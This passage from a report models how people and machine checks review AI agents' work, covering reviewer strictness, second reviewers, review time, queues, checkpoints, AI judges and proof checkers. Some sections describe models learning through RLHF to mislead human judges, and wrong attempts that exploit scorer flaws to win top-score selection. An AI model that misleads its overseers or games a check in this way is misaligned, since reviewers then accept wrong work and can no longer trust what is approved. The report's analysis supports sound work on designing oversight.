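A stricter standard also improves the precision of late acceptances. For the agent that can do only half its tasks, precision at the first three reviews was 75%, 50% and 24% under the original standard, and 93%, 88% and 79% under a standard one step stricter.

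Iyengar observed the same shift with an AI checker that scored a coding agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, submitting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker discarded correct patches and the agent had no second try. Iyengar's planning method used a pilot to set the threshold. It used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. The test counted an issue without a submission as a failure and gave wrong patches no extra penalty, so a positive L would have favoured strictness even more.

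Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse this trade-off for checkers in general. The average number of attempts until an acceptance is 1/s, and a very strict standard can improve the result at the price of a great many attempts. Their formula for the quality of the result uses Youden's index, J = a − b, a common summary of a test's accuracy. In this report's notation, it becomes

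precision = p + p(1 − p)J/s.

If the reviewer accepts correct and wrong work equally often, J is zero and reviewing is no better than picking an attempt at random. But J alone is a poor guide to the best standard. J is 0.70 in the running example and 0.69 when the standard is half a step stricter, yet precision rises from 75% to 85%. The difference comes from s, because the stricter reviewer accepts fewer attempts.

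Being stricter can raise a reviewer's precision only so far, because some defects leave no trace that the reviewer would recognise. The bell-curve model leaves out such defects, so in it a strict enough reviewer can reach any precision. Suppose that 40% of attempts are correct and that a tenth of the wrong ones look perfect to the reviewer. The reviewer will accept these as often as correct ones, whatever the standard, so precision can't exceed 0.4/(0.4 + 0.06), or 87%. Some of the silent defects that programmers missed in the experiments described earlier may have been of this kind. A reviewer needs better tests, more knowledge or a colleague to find them.

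### A second reviewer

A team can send each accepted attempt to a second reviewer and use it only if both accept it. If the reviewers have the same error rates and err independently, both accept a correct attempt with probability 0.9², or 81%, and a wrong one with probability 0.2², or 4%. The share of accepted attempts that are correct rises from 75% to 93%. Each accepted attempt then takes an average of 4.3 reviews instead of 2.1, or 170 minutes of work instead of 83.

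With the same number of attempts, the second reviewer is worth that extra time once L exceeds about 240 minutes. With two reviewers, using the agent remains worthwhile up to an L of about 770 minutes, compared with 387 for one reviewer. But a single reviewer who was one step stricter also reached 93%, in 151 minutes. If reviewers accept wrong work mainly because they approve attempts they are unsure about, a stricter standard is the remedy that takes less time. A second reviewer is more useful if they know something the first one doesn't.

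Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, derive general formulas for factory inspection, assuming that inspectors err independently. If all inspectors must accept an item, the chance of accepting a bad one is the product of each inspector's chance of doing so, but the chance of rejecting a good one rises with every inspector added. They find unanimity "excessively severe" unless errors are very rare, and majority decisions more robust.

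That objection is weaker when an agent can easily produce another attempt. In the running example, a majority of three reviewers accepts 97% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, for a precision of 86%. Even if the third reviewer reads an attempt only when the first two disagree, each accepted attempt takes 5.0 reviews on average. Requiring two reviewers to both accept an attempt gives higher precision with fewer reviews, and the agent can easily replace the correct attempts they reject.

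All of these figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the second reviewer accepts every wrong attempt that the first accepted, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated specification, but still rejects 10% of correct attempts at random. Precision then falls from 75% to 73%, while the number of reviews per accepted attempt rises from 2.1 to 3.3. If the second reviewer catches half of the first one's false acceptances, precision is 84%. A second review raises precision only if the second reviewer is more likely to accept the correct attempts that passed the first review than the wrong ones that did. Iyengar proves a similar condition for majority votes among AI judges.

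Experiments on double inspection suggest that two people's errors can be close to independent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. In the first experiment, second inspectors didn't see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71%, compared with the 64% expected from two people who each found 40% independently.

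The pairs did better than that partly because their members individually found slightly more targets, 50% and 46%. Two independent searchers with those rates would have found 73% between them, so the members' errors were close to independent. Pairs spent about twice as long per image (15.3 seconds against 8.0) and raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over 320 images against 1.6. In terms of agent review, b fell by about half and a fell slightly.

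In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed a colleague had made. The marks were scripted, and all of them were correct for the first three quarters of the images. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image and first inspectors spent 8.9. In the last quarter, the marks disappeared, as if the colleague had stopped paying attention. Second inspectors then found 34% of the targets and people working alone found 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairs still found 67% of the targets.

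Both experiments had about 20 people per role, and the task suited double inspection. A letter hidden at a random place in visual noise is easy to miss by chance, and several participants found each target. By contrast, two reviewers of a legal memo may both miss an error because neither knows the relevant case, and more effort from either wouldn't help.

Evidence from workplaces is less encouraging. Cymek describes two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In a simulated chemical plant, another study she describes, two people together did no more cross-checking than one. Studies of mammograms read by two radiologists have found anything from a small gain to none. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites hospital observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about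 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks didn't significantly reduce medication errors.

A second reviewer should therefore start from the task's requirements and form a judgment before seeing the first reviewer's notes. This is difficult under the fastest procedure, which sends the second reviewer only accepted attempts, because the reviewer knows that a colleague has already approved each one. If both reviewers read every attempt, the second can't tell from the queue which ones the first accepted, but each accepted attempt then takes 230 minutes of work, almost as long as doing the task by hand. A compromise is to send the second reviewer one rejected attempt for every three accepted ones, which raises the time per accepted attempt from 170 minutes to 189.

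## How long to check and how many reviews fit in a week

A team that wants fewer wrong acceptances can add a second reviewer or give the first one more time. So far we have assumed that every review takes 40 minutes. In practice, reviewers choose how long to read, and that choice affects how many defects they miss and how many tasks they can review in a week.

### The best length for a review

Lijo treats checking as a search. If an attempt has a defect, the chance that the reviewer has found it after R minutes is

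1 − e^(−R/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find a defect that is there. Each further minute finds the same fraction of the defects that remain, so the early minutes find the most. The false acceptance rate b is the chance of still having missed the defect, e^(−R/κ). In the running example b is 20% after 40 minutes, so κ is about 25 minutes.

Suppose the reviewer checks one attempt and does the task by hand if they find a defect. Missing a defect then costs L minutes more than finding it, so reading and missed defects together cost an average of

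R + (1 − p) × L × e^(−R/κ).

The reviewer should stop once another minute of reading would prevent less than a minute of later loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best review time:

R = κ ln((1 − p)L/κ).

With L at 240 minutes this is 44 minutes, close to the 40 assumed so far. With L at 600 it is 66.

At the best review time, the share of tasks that end with a missed defect is κ/L, whatever the agent's success rate. A better agent produces fewer defects, so the reviewer can stop sooner but still misses just as many. The share falls only when the agent's defect rate, 1 − p, drops below κ/L. Checking then takes more time than it saves, so the reviewer skips it and every defect gets through. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, and a defect takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and 600 if they don't. L is therefore 590 minutes, and checking isn't worth the time below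 a defect rate of 5/590, or 0.85%.

The next table applies the formula to the running example.

| Success rate (p) | Best review, L = 240 | Tasks with a missed defect | Best review, L = 2,400 | Tasks with a missed defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44 minutes | 10.4% | do the task by hand | – |
| 60% | 34 minutes | 10.4% | 91 minutes | 1.0% |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 10.4% | 74 minutes | 1.0% |
| 90% | none | 10.0% | 56 minutes | 1.0% |
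| 95% | none | 5.0% | 39 minutes | 1.0% |
| 99% | none | 1.0% | none | 1.0% |

As long as checking is still worthwhile, dividing the defect rate by ten cuts reading time by the same amount, 2.3κ, or 57 minutes in the example. If the stakes are high enough, moving from 90% to 99% correct saves the reviewer as much time as moving from 99% to 99.9%.

Making defects easier to find shortens reviews and reduces missed defects. If source links or better tests halved κ in the running example, the best review time with L at 240 would fall from 44 minutes to 30, and missed defects would fall from 10.4% of tasks to 5.2%.

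Lijo's model leaves out false rejections, which matter more as the agent improves. Suppose a reviewer also rejects 10% of the correct attempts they check and redoes them by hand. With a success rate of 80% and L at 240, a 16-minute review would then use up 60 minutes on average: 16 of reading, 25 from missed defects and 19 of needless manual work. Accepting every attempt unread would use up 48. The reviewer should therefore stop checking at a lower success rate than the table suggests.

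Longer reviews also help less than a stricter standard when the reviewer can keep asking for new attempts. With L at 600 and a still at 90%, extending each review from 40 minutes to about 65 raises the average reviewing time per accepted attempt from 83 minutes to 161. The average total, which includes the time later lost to wrong acceptances, falls from 293 minutes to 252. That is still more than the 240 minutes the task takes by hand and the 214-minute total for the reviewer who was one step stricter.

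### Why overtrust looks faster

The best review time depends on the reviewer's belief about the agent's defect rate. A reviewer who believes that the rate is m times lower than it is will read for κ ln m fewer minutes and miss m times as many defects. The total loss, including the later cost of those defects, is

κ(m − 1 − ln m).

A reviewer who thinks the example's agent is right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 40%, underestimates the defect rate by a factor of three. With L at 240, they read for 16 minutes instead of 44. This saves 27 minutes of review per task but raises missed defects from 10% of tasks to 31%, which adds 50 minutes of work per task later, for a net loss of about 22 minutes. A reviewer who made the opposite mistake, believing 40% when the true figure is 80%, would lose only 11 minutes per task. A reviewer who is unsure should therefore err towards trusting the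 agent too little.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo re-examines, found a similar pattern in people. Consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, the time saved outweighed the extra errors only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. Lijo adds that overtrust may not be the cause, because consultants who thought little was at stake would also have checked less.

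Lijo's own experiment tested AI reviewers rather than people. Each reviewer, a copy of the model Claude Sonnet 5.5, could check the nine figures in a brief by looking up lines in companies' published accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 600 minutes lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewers checked more as it rose, but the increase was more abrupt than the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews, they looked up either none or all of the nine figures. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters of them checked nothing, and from 10% up, they all checked everything. Partial checks would have had some value, since one lookup caught 32% of planted errors and three caught 48%.

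In the part of the experiment described earlier, the instructions gave an error rate of 3% when the true rate was 30%. The reviewers saved 21 minutes of lookups per brief, but the errors they missed led to an average loss of 135 minutes. They missed errors only because they didn't look up the relevant lines. In all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, they corrected it. A warning to treat the drafter's stated record as unverified barely helped. Of the 40 reviewers who received it, 26 called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

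The results come from one model whose instructions stated its costs. They also can't be used to test the prediction that a better agent leaves the number of missed defects unchanged, because nine lookups were always enough to find the error.

Reviewers may also check too little even when they know the true defect rate, if someone else bears part of the loss. In the formula, a reviewer who bears only a third of L spends as much time on review as one who bears all of it but believes the defect rate is a third of its true value. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict between a worker and an employer. In its model, a rational worker can delegate more and check less when AI improves, leaving the employer worse off. A small difference in error-detection ability can switch a worker from checking the AI's work to accepting it unread.

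### When the formula fails

Some of Lijo's results depend on the assumption that the detection curve is exponential. When Lijo tried curves on which finding a defect becomes steadily harder or easier as the search goes on, the best review time no longer fell by a fixed amount for each tenfold improvement in the agent, and the share of missed defects changed with the agent's quality. The result about overtrust holds for any detection curve. Lijo proves that a reviewer who trusts an agent too much never spends longer on a review, or misses fewer defects, than one who trusts it the right amount.

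The formula also assumes that the reviewer reads for the whole planned time, even after finding a defect. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject can stop at the first defect. In Lijo's example, missed defects would then be 0.60% of drafts when 30% of drafts are defective, and 0.84% when 2% are. The reviewer would miss slightly more defects with a better agent because they would check its work less.

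Reviewers also can't find some defects, however long they read. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a detection curve that levels off for this reason. Suppose, as before, that a tenth of wrong attempts look perfect, and that the reviewer still accepts 20% of wrong attempts after 40 minutes. With L at 240 and the best review time, 13.6% of tasks would end with a missed defect if the agent's success rate were 40%, and 9.6% if it were 80%. In this case a better agent does reduce missed defects, because it makes fewer that nobody can see.

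A team can estimate its own curve by having reviewers look for planted defects under different time limits. It can't estimate κ from the programmers' times reported earlier, because those times include repairs.

### The ceiling on speedup

If a person reviews every output, the work can't go faster than the review. The maximum speedup is H divided by the time spent on review and waiting. This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

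For GPT-5 on GDPval, Lijo divides the 404 minutes of manual work by the 113.5 minutes needed for the run and its review, which gives a maximum speedup of 3.56 times. GPT-5 would reach that only if every output were acceptable or took no time to repair. A model that finished instantly would raise the maximum only to 3.7. The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 with unlimited retries was already 3.02, so better models can add little speed unless reviews also get shorter.

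The ceiling is fixed only for a given length of review, and reviews may well get shorter. In the running example, the ceiling is 240/40, or six times. If the agent's success rate rose to 80% and the reviewer responded by reading for the best time of 16 minutes, the ceiling would rise to about 15 times.

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that if a fixed share of a task's decisions needs human instructions or checking, a task twice as long takes twice as much human effort, and a better agent only lowers the effort per decision. Liang acknowledges that this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. It could be wrong if one instruction settled many decisions, or if the agent learned during the task.

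### Queues before the limit

The reviewer in the running example needs an average of 2.08 reviews to accept an attempt, which takes 83 minutes per task. With 30 hours a week for reviewing, the reviewer can therefore finish about 21 tasks, compared with 7.5 by hand. Adding agents or making their runs faster doesn't raise the 21-task limit.

Long waits begin before the week is full, because tasks arrive unevenly and some need many reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate the wait with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result of queueing theory for a single server and tasks that arrive at random:

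average wait = (ρ/(1 − ρ)) × ((1 + c²)/2) × average time per task.

Here ρ is the share of available hours in use, and c² is the variance of the time per task divided by the square of the average time. In the running example, c² is 0.52.

| New tasks per week | Share of reviewing hours used | Average wait before the first review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 0.9 hours |
| 15 | 69% | 2.4 hours |
| 18 | 83% | 5.3 hours |
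| 20 | 93% | 13 hours |
| 21 | 97% | 37 hours |
| 22 | over 100% | grows without limit |

The waits are in reviewing hours, so a 37-hour wait lasts more than a week. Going from 18 tasks a week to 20 increases the work by a ninth but makes the wait two and a half times as long.

The table assumes that someone else fixes wrongly accepted attempts. If the same reviewer has to fix them, and each takes 480 minutes including redoing the task (so L is 240), the average time per task rises from 83 minutes to 203, because a quarter of accepted attempts are wrong. The reviewer can then finish fewer than nine tasks a week, hardly more than by hand.

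Returned work also makes the queue less predictable. Bartolucci and Vivo show that an agent can reduce the average time per task and still lengthen the wait, because a few tasks that come back hold up all the others. In the running example, this happens when fewer than about six tasks arrive each week. If every task takes exactly 240 minutes by hand, the average wait at five tasks a week is 4.7 hours with the agent and 4 hours without it. At seven tasks a week, working by hand would take up 93% of the available hours, and the agent shortens the average wait from 28 hours to 14.

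A person who gets eight tasks a week and does them all by hand falls further and further behind. They can keep up only by using the agent for at least 41% of the tasks. At nine tasks a week, they fall behind even if they use the agent for every task.

A full queue also affects how carefully people check. Each minute spent on one attempt delays everything behind it, so Bartolucci and Vivo count that delay as well as the reading time. If the delay makes each minute count twice as much, the best review in the running example becomes 17 minutes shorter and missed defects double. In one of their illustrations, the incoming drafts become riskier, which lengthens the queue. The reviewer then checks only drafts with at least a 33% risk of error, up from 11%.

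These figures are calculated from invented values. The model also treats all reviewers as one pool, but in practice work often queues for one or two senior people. Waits would also be longer if work arrived in bunches around deadlines. Even so, a team that knows how long its reviews take and how much work comes back can use the formula to decide how many tasks to give its agents.

### Twice as many papers for one committee

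The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced this problem in 2026. AI had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems, but a committee still had to judge them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in early November.

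The committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member. If a committee of the same size had handled 800 papers, there would have been eight per member. Each paper also usually needs several readers. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also grew, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

STOC tried to limit the number of submissions and make each one easier to judge. Its *Call for Papers* allows each author at most five submissions, which are posted publicly with the authors' names. The committee hoped public posting would discourage unfinished drafts. Reviewers may use language models to help check correctness, but must evaluate the work themselves.

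Authors also have to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch it, but let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This can save hours of reading, but the talk tests the authors' understanding of the result rather than its correctness, so reviewers could falsely reject a correct paper.

The limit of five restricts how much each author can submit, but not how many authors can submit. Submissions doubled despite the limit, though they might have grown more without it. The number under review may have fallen since, because STOC treats papers without a video by November 16 as withdrawn. Decisions are due on February 1, 2027, so it is too early to know how well the committee coped.

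### Checking during a run

A reviewer can also inspect a long run at checkpoints instead of waiting for the finished output. If an early mistake would spoil everything after it, a check halfway through can catch it before the agent continues.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Most checked the final result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then wrote a program that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total expected time, given the chance of an error at each step and the time needed to check, find the mistake and redo the work.

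In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in runs of 8 to 16 steps. Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They reduced it by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the latest steps.

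The saving for a busy reviewer may be smaller. Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the total time, and a reviewer who can do other work during that time gains little from a shorter wait but still has to respond to every interruption. Also, every run in the main comparison contained a mistake. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues used to place the checkpoints, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and checkpoints would only add time to those runs.

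Checkpoints can still save reviewing time if the agent can continue from the last approved step. Suppose the running example's task divides into equal parts, each equally likely to be correct, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. Reading all the parts takes 40 minutes, and the reviewer needs another 5 minutes at each check to get back into the work. When a part is wrong, the agent redoes only that part.

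| Checks in a run without mistakes | Average reviewing time until the whole task is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 (at the end) | 113 minutes |
| 2 | 79 minutes |
| 3 | 75 minutes |
| 4 | 75 minutes |
| 8 | 90 minutes |

With two checks, the reviewer no longer has to read a new first half when the second half contains a mistake. With more than four checks, the interruptions take more time than the shorter retries save.

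For longer runs, Liang suggests placing checkpoints so that the agent has at least an 80% chance of getting from one to the next without a mistake. This allows 22 steps between checks if each step is 99% reliable, and 223 if each is 99.9% reliable. A run twice as long needs twice as many checks. Liang's rule doesn't account for the time each check takes, so it may result in too many checks or too few.

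All these calculations assume that a person can judge a partial result. Halfway through a shopping task, a reviewer can tell whether the right items are in the basket. But a half-finished software repair may not show whether it will work, and in the coding runs described earlier, the first steps didn't show which attempts would succeed.

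## Screening attempts by machine first

In every method so far, a person reads each attempt, in full or in part. A machine check can discard many of the bad attempts before anyone reads them. The check can be an automatic test, a proof checker, a scoring model or an AI judge, and it usually costs cents. The agent can then make new attempts to replace the discarded ones.

### What the reviewer sees after a check

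Suppose a check in the running example passes 95% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 attempts, it passes 38 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. The reviewer's queue shrinks from 100 attempts to 56, and the share of correct attempts in it rises from 40% to 68%.

If the reviewer's errors are independent of the check's, the reviewer accepts 34.2 of the correct attempts and 3.6 of the wrong ones. Precision rises from 75% to 90%. Each accepted attempt takes 59 minutes of review instead of 83, and 2.6 runs instead of 2.1. The agent stays worth using until L reaches about 1,660 minutes, compared with 387 without the check.

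The check also makes weaker agents usable. When L is zero, a review is worthwhile if at least 18.5% of the attempts in the queue are correct. Attempts from an agent that succeeds only 6.7% of the time can meet that threshold once the check has removed most of the failures.

A machine can be stricter than a person, because when it discards a correct attempt, the agent only has to run again. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a check with the same skill that passed 70% of correct attempts could pass only 5% of wrong ones. Precision after the human review would then be 98%, and each accepted attempt would take 48 minutes of review and 3.9 runs. That is 11 minutes less review and about 1.2 more runs than with the lenient check.

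But screening can hide useful evidence. Suppose the original check screens attempts by the agent that succeeds 80% of the time on half its tasks and never on the rest. A first attempt that passes is correct 68% of the time. That falls to 38% for a second attempt that passes after one rejection, and to 14% for a third that passes after two. A reviewer who sees only the passing attempt can't tell these cases apart, so the queue should show how many attempts at the task the check has already rejected.

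### When the check and the reviewer miss the same errors

A wrong attempt that passes the machine check may be more likely than other wrong attempts to fool the reviewer. In the example, a reviewer who reads all 60 wrong attempts accepts 12 of them. In the worst case, all 12 are among the 18 that pass the check. The table compares this case with one where the reviewer's errors are independent of the check's, and with one halfway between. Total times include time lost later because of a wrong acceptance, such as time spent redoing the task.

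| Machine check | Wrong attempts the reviewer accepts | Precision | Review time per accepted attempt | Total time, L = 240 | Total time, L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 60 | 75% | 83 min | 203 min | 293 min |
| Independent errors | 3.6 of 18 | 90% | 59 min | 105 min | 139 min |
| Halfway | 7.8 of 18 | 81% | 53 min | 142 min | 209 min |
| Fully shared errors | 12 of 18 | 74% | 48 min | 173 min | 267 min |

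With fully shared errors, the check saves reading time but doesn't improve the accepted work. Precision even falls slightly, because the check discards a few correct attempts.

A team can find out which row applies by measuring b on wrong attempts that have passed the check. A pilot with unscreened attempts would measure b as 20% in every row, even though the reviewer in the last row accepts 67% of the wrong attempts that pass the check. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers accepted about 55% of the silent defects, all of which the supplied checks had missed. At that rate, precision in the example would be 78%, barely higher than without a check. Screening also makes errors rarer in the queue, which may make the reviewer less inclined to reject attempts.

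### Picking the top score

Some checks give a score instead of a verdict. A team can pass every attempt above a threshold or send the reviewer only the highest-scoring attempt. Over many attempts, these two uses of the same scorer can give opposite results.

Suppose 40 of every 100 attempts are correct, and a scorer ranks them all above the ordinary wrong ones. Suppose also that another 2 attempts are wrong but exploit a flaw in the scorer, so they score highest of all. A threshold just below the correct attempts then passes the 40 correct attempts and the 2 exploits.

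| Attempts | Random choice among those above the threshold is correct | Highest-scoring attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 84% | 81% |
| 8 | 94% | 84% |
| 16 | 95% | 72% |
| 50 | 95% | 36% |
| 100 | 95% | 13% |

Exploits remain a small share of the attempts that score above the threshold, no matter how many attempts the agent makes. But if any attempt is an exploit, an exploit gets the highest score, and 100 attempts almost always include at least one.

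The reviewer may not notice that the chosen attempt is wrong. If the scorer rewards a confident summary or a tidy layout, those features may persuade a person too. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts then favors the incorrect attempts that people are most likely to accept, so b is higher for the chosen attempt than for an average one.

Training a model on human approval applies a similar selection to far more outputs. In 2024 Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such training raised the share of wrong answers people accepted by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems, while the model got no better at either task. The models are old and the judges had only a few minutes per answer, so the size of the effect may be different for a 40-minute review of a current agent.

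More recently, Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming problems and found that wrong programs by stronger models passed the original tests more often. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. On mathematics, 16 of 19 scoring models also passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two models. That difference disappeared when Iyengar reset each threshold to pass 90% of each model's correct answers. A team should therefore measure its check again whenever it changes agents, even if the check stays the same.

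Picking the attempt with the top score can still be the better method. Iyengar shows that, over many attempts, its success depends on how often attempts at the very top of the score range are correct, and that rate may be higher or lower than the rate among all accepted attempts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, picking by a score that combined many weak checkers gave the right answer 86% to 93% of the time, while choosing among answers that AI judges had accepted did so about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking by the same combined score was right only 43% of the time, and using a single AI judge was right 46% to 49% of the time. When a coding agent made two or more attempts per issue, picking the highest-scoring patch worked better than every threshold Iyengar tried.

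### When more AI judges lower precision

If one AI judge makes mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take the majority verdict. Iyengar gives the exact condition under which this backfires. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one judge accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. With many attempts, voting lowers the precision of accepted work when

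F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

so voting does harm when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

Suppose that 40% of answers are correct, and that every judge accepts the same 90% of them and rejects the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% are deceptive and fool a judge 75% of the time, while the others fool a judge 5% of the time. A single judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones, for a precision of 56%. A large panel still accepts 90% of correct answers, but it accepts all of the deceptive ones, or 60% of wrong answers, so precision falls to 50%.

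Precision can rise even when a panel accepts more wrong answers than a single judge, provided it also accepts enough additional correct ones. If each judge had only a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, a large panel would accept all the correct answers, and precision would rise from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition with eight AI judges. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, which meets the condition for harm. But final success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, so the extra verdicts were mostly a waste of money. On GPQA, nine verdicts reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised final success by up to 4.8 points.

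### Fixed rules against a pilot

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses a pilot to determine how many attempts to make, which models to use, and how much to spend on checking. Iyengar tested it on public records from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, covering 26 models, 175 agent systems and six kinds of check. Iyengar did not run any models again, but did execute 80,403 recorded programs to see which tests they passed. In a typical test, SPLIT produced a plan based on 32 attempts at each of half the tasks, and Iyengar scored the plan on the other half.

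The best version of SPLIT for each setting came within 0.65 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Simple rules did well in some places and badly in others:

- Always using the strongest model fell about 12 points short on mathematics problems. When the budget was small, it couldn't pay for even one attempt by that model.
- Using one judge verdict per answer was almost ideal on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short on GPQA.
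- Using nine verdicts per answer fell 1.7 points short on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, because each verdict cost as much as another answer.
- Keeping one acceptance threshold for a coding agent, regardless of the number of attempts, fell 2.6 points short.

A pilot doesn't guarantee a good plan. One version of SPLIT treated the check as equally accurate on every coding issue and fell 2.4 points short, hardly better than the fixed threshold. A version that let accuracy vary between issues fell only 0.3 points short.

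The pilots were also much larger than most teams could run. Half of MATH-500, with 32 answers per problem, comes to 8,000 labelled answers. A computer can mark these against known solutions, but a person taking 40 minutes on each would need more than 5,000 hours. A team without automatic labels can use the same approach, but it would have far less data and would have to choose among only a few plans. SPLIT's results don't cover human reviewers, whose errors may or may not overlap with those of AI judges.

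### AI code reviewers in November 2026

Two recent studies tested AI models as code reviewers and found very different error rates. The more favourable study, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), had six models judge 1,036 short Python and Java programs, 612 of them buggy. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 10.6% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix.

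Many of those rejections were right. Farrag looked for counterexamples and found real defects in dozens of programs labelled correct. With corrected labels, the false rejection rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the search concentrated on programs the reviewers had rejected.

Asking the reviewer for a fix can save more work than it adds. When a reviewer correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time, or 85% under the strictest tests. But when it rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5% of its edits failed the tests or didn't run, so a proposed fix needs to be checked like any new attempt.

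Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave reviewers a harder job by selecting 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework, that had all passed a benchmark's tests. Stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, and could run code and write their own tests.

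| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | under 1 cent |

These reviewers improve a stream of patches only modestly. If one patch in six is wrong, as among Django patches that pass the benchmark, keeping only the patches that Opus accepts at high effort raises the share that are correct from 83% to 91%.

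Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how they selected faulty code. Farrag's buggy programs had failed the tests for their task, whereas every wrong patch in the Django study had already passed a set of tests, so the errors that were easy to catch were gone. A team that uses an AI reviewer after its tests should expect error rates closer to those in the Django study.

The Django rates may be too pessimistic, though. For 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the stronger test may have checked behaviour that the issue didn't require. Without those patches, Shen and colleagues could no longer show that more effort improved accuracy. The patches came from one project, and two of the three researchers work for a company whose product includes this kind of AI review.

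Having the same model review a patch again seems to add little. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Unless it has a bug, the checker accepts only valid proofs, so b is close to zero for the statement as written.

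A proof checker makes attempts with very low success rates worthwhile. If an agent proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing a proof. A person who spent 40 minutes reading each attempt would need an average of 667 hours to find one. With a checker, nobody has to read any of the attempts to find a proof and know that it is valid.

The person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

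An error in the statement affects every attempt, so more attempts can't fix it. If 10% of formal statements are wrong and a reviewer with the running example's error rates checks them, 2.4% of the statements they approve will be wrong. But the reviewer reads each statement only once, and can spend far longer on it than they could on each of 3,000 attempts. The method works only for tasks that someone can specify this precisely, which include much of mathematics and some software but few legal memos.

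### Tests that agents can cheat

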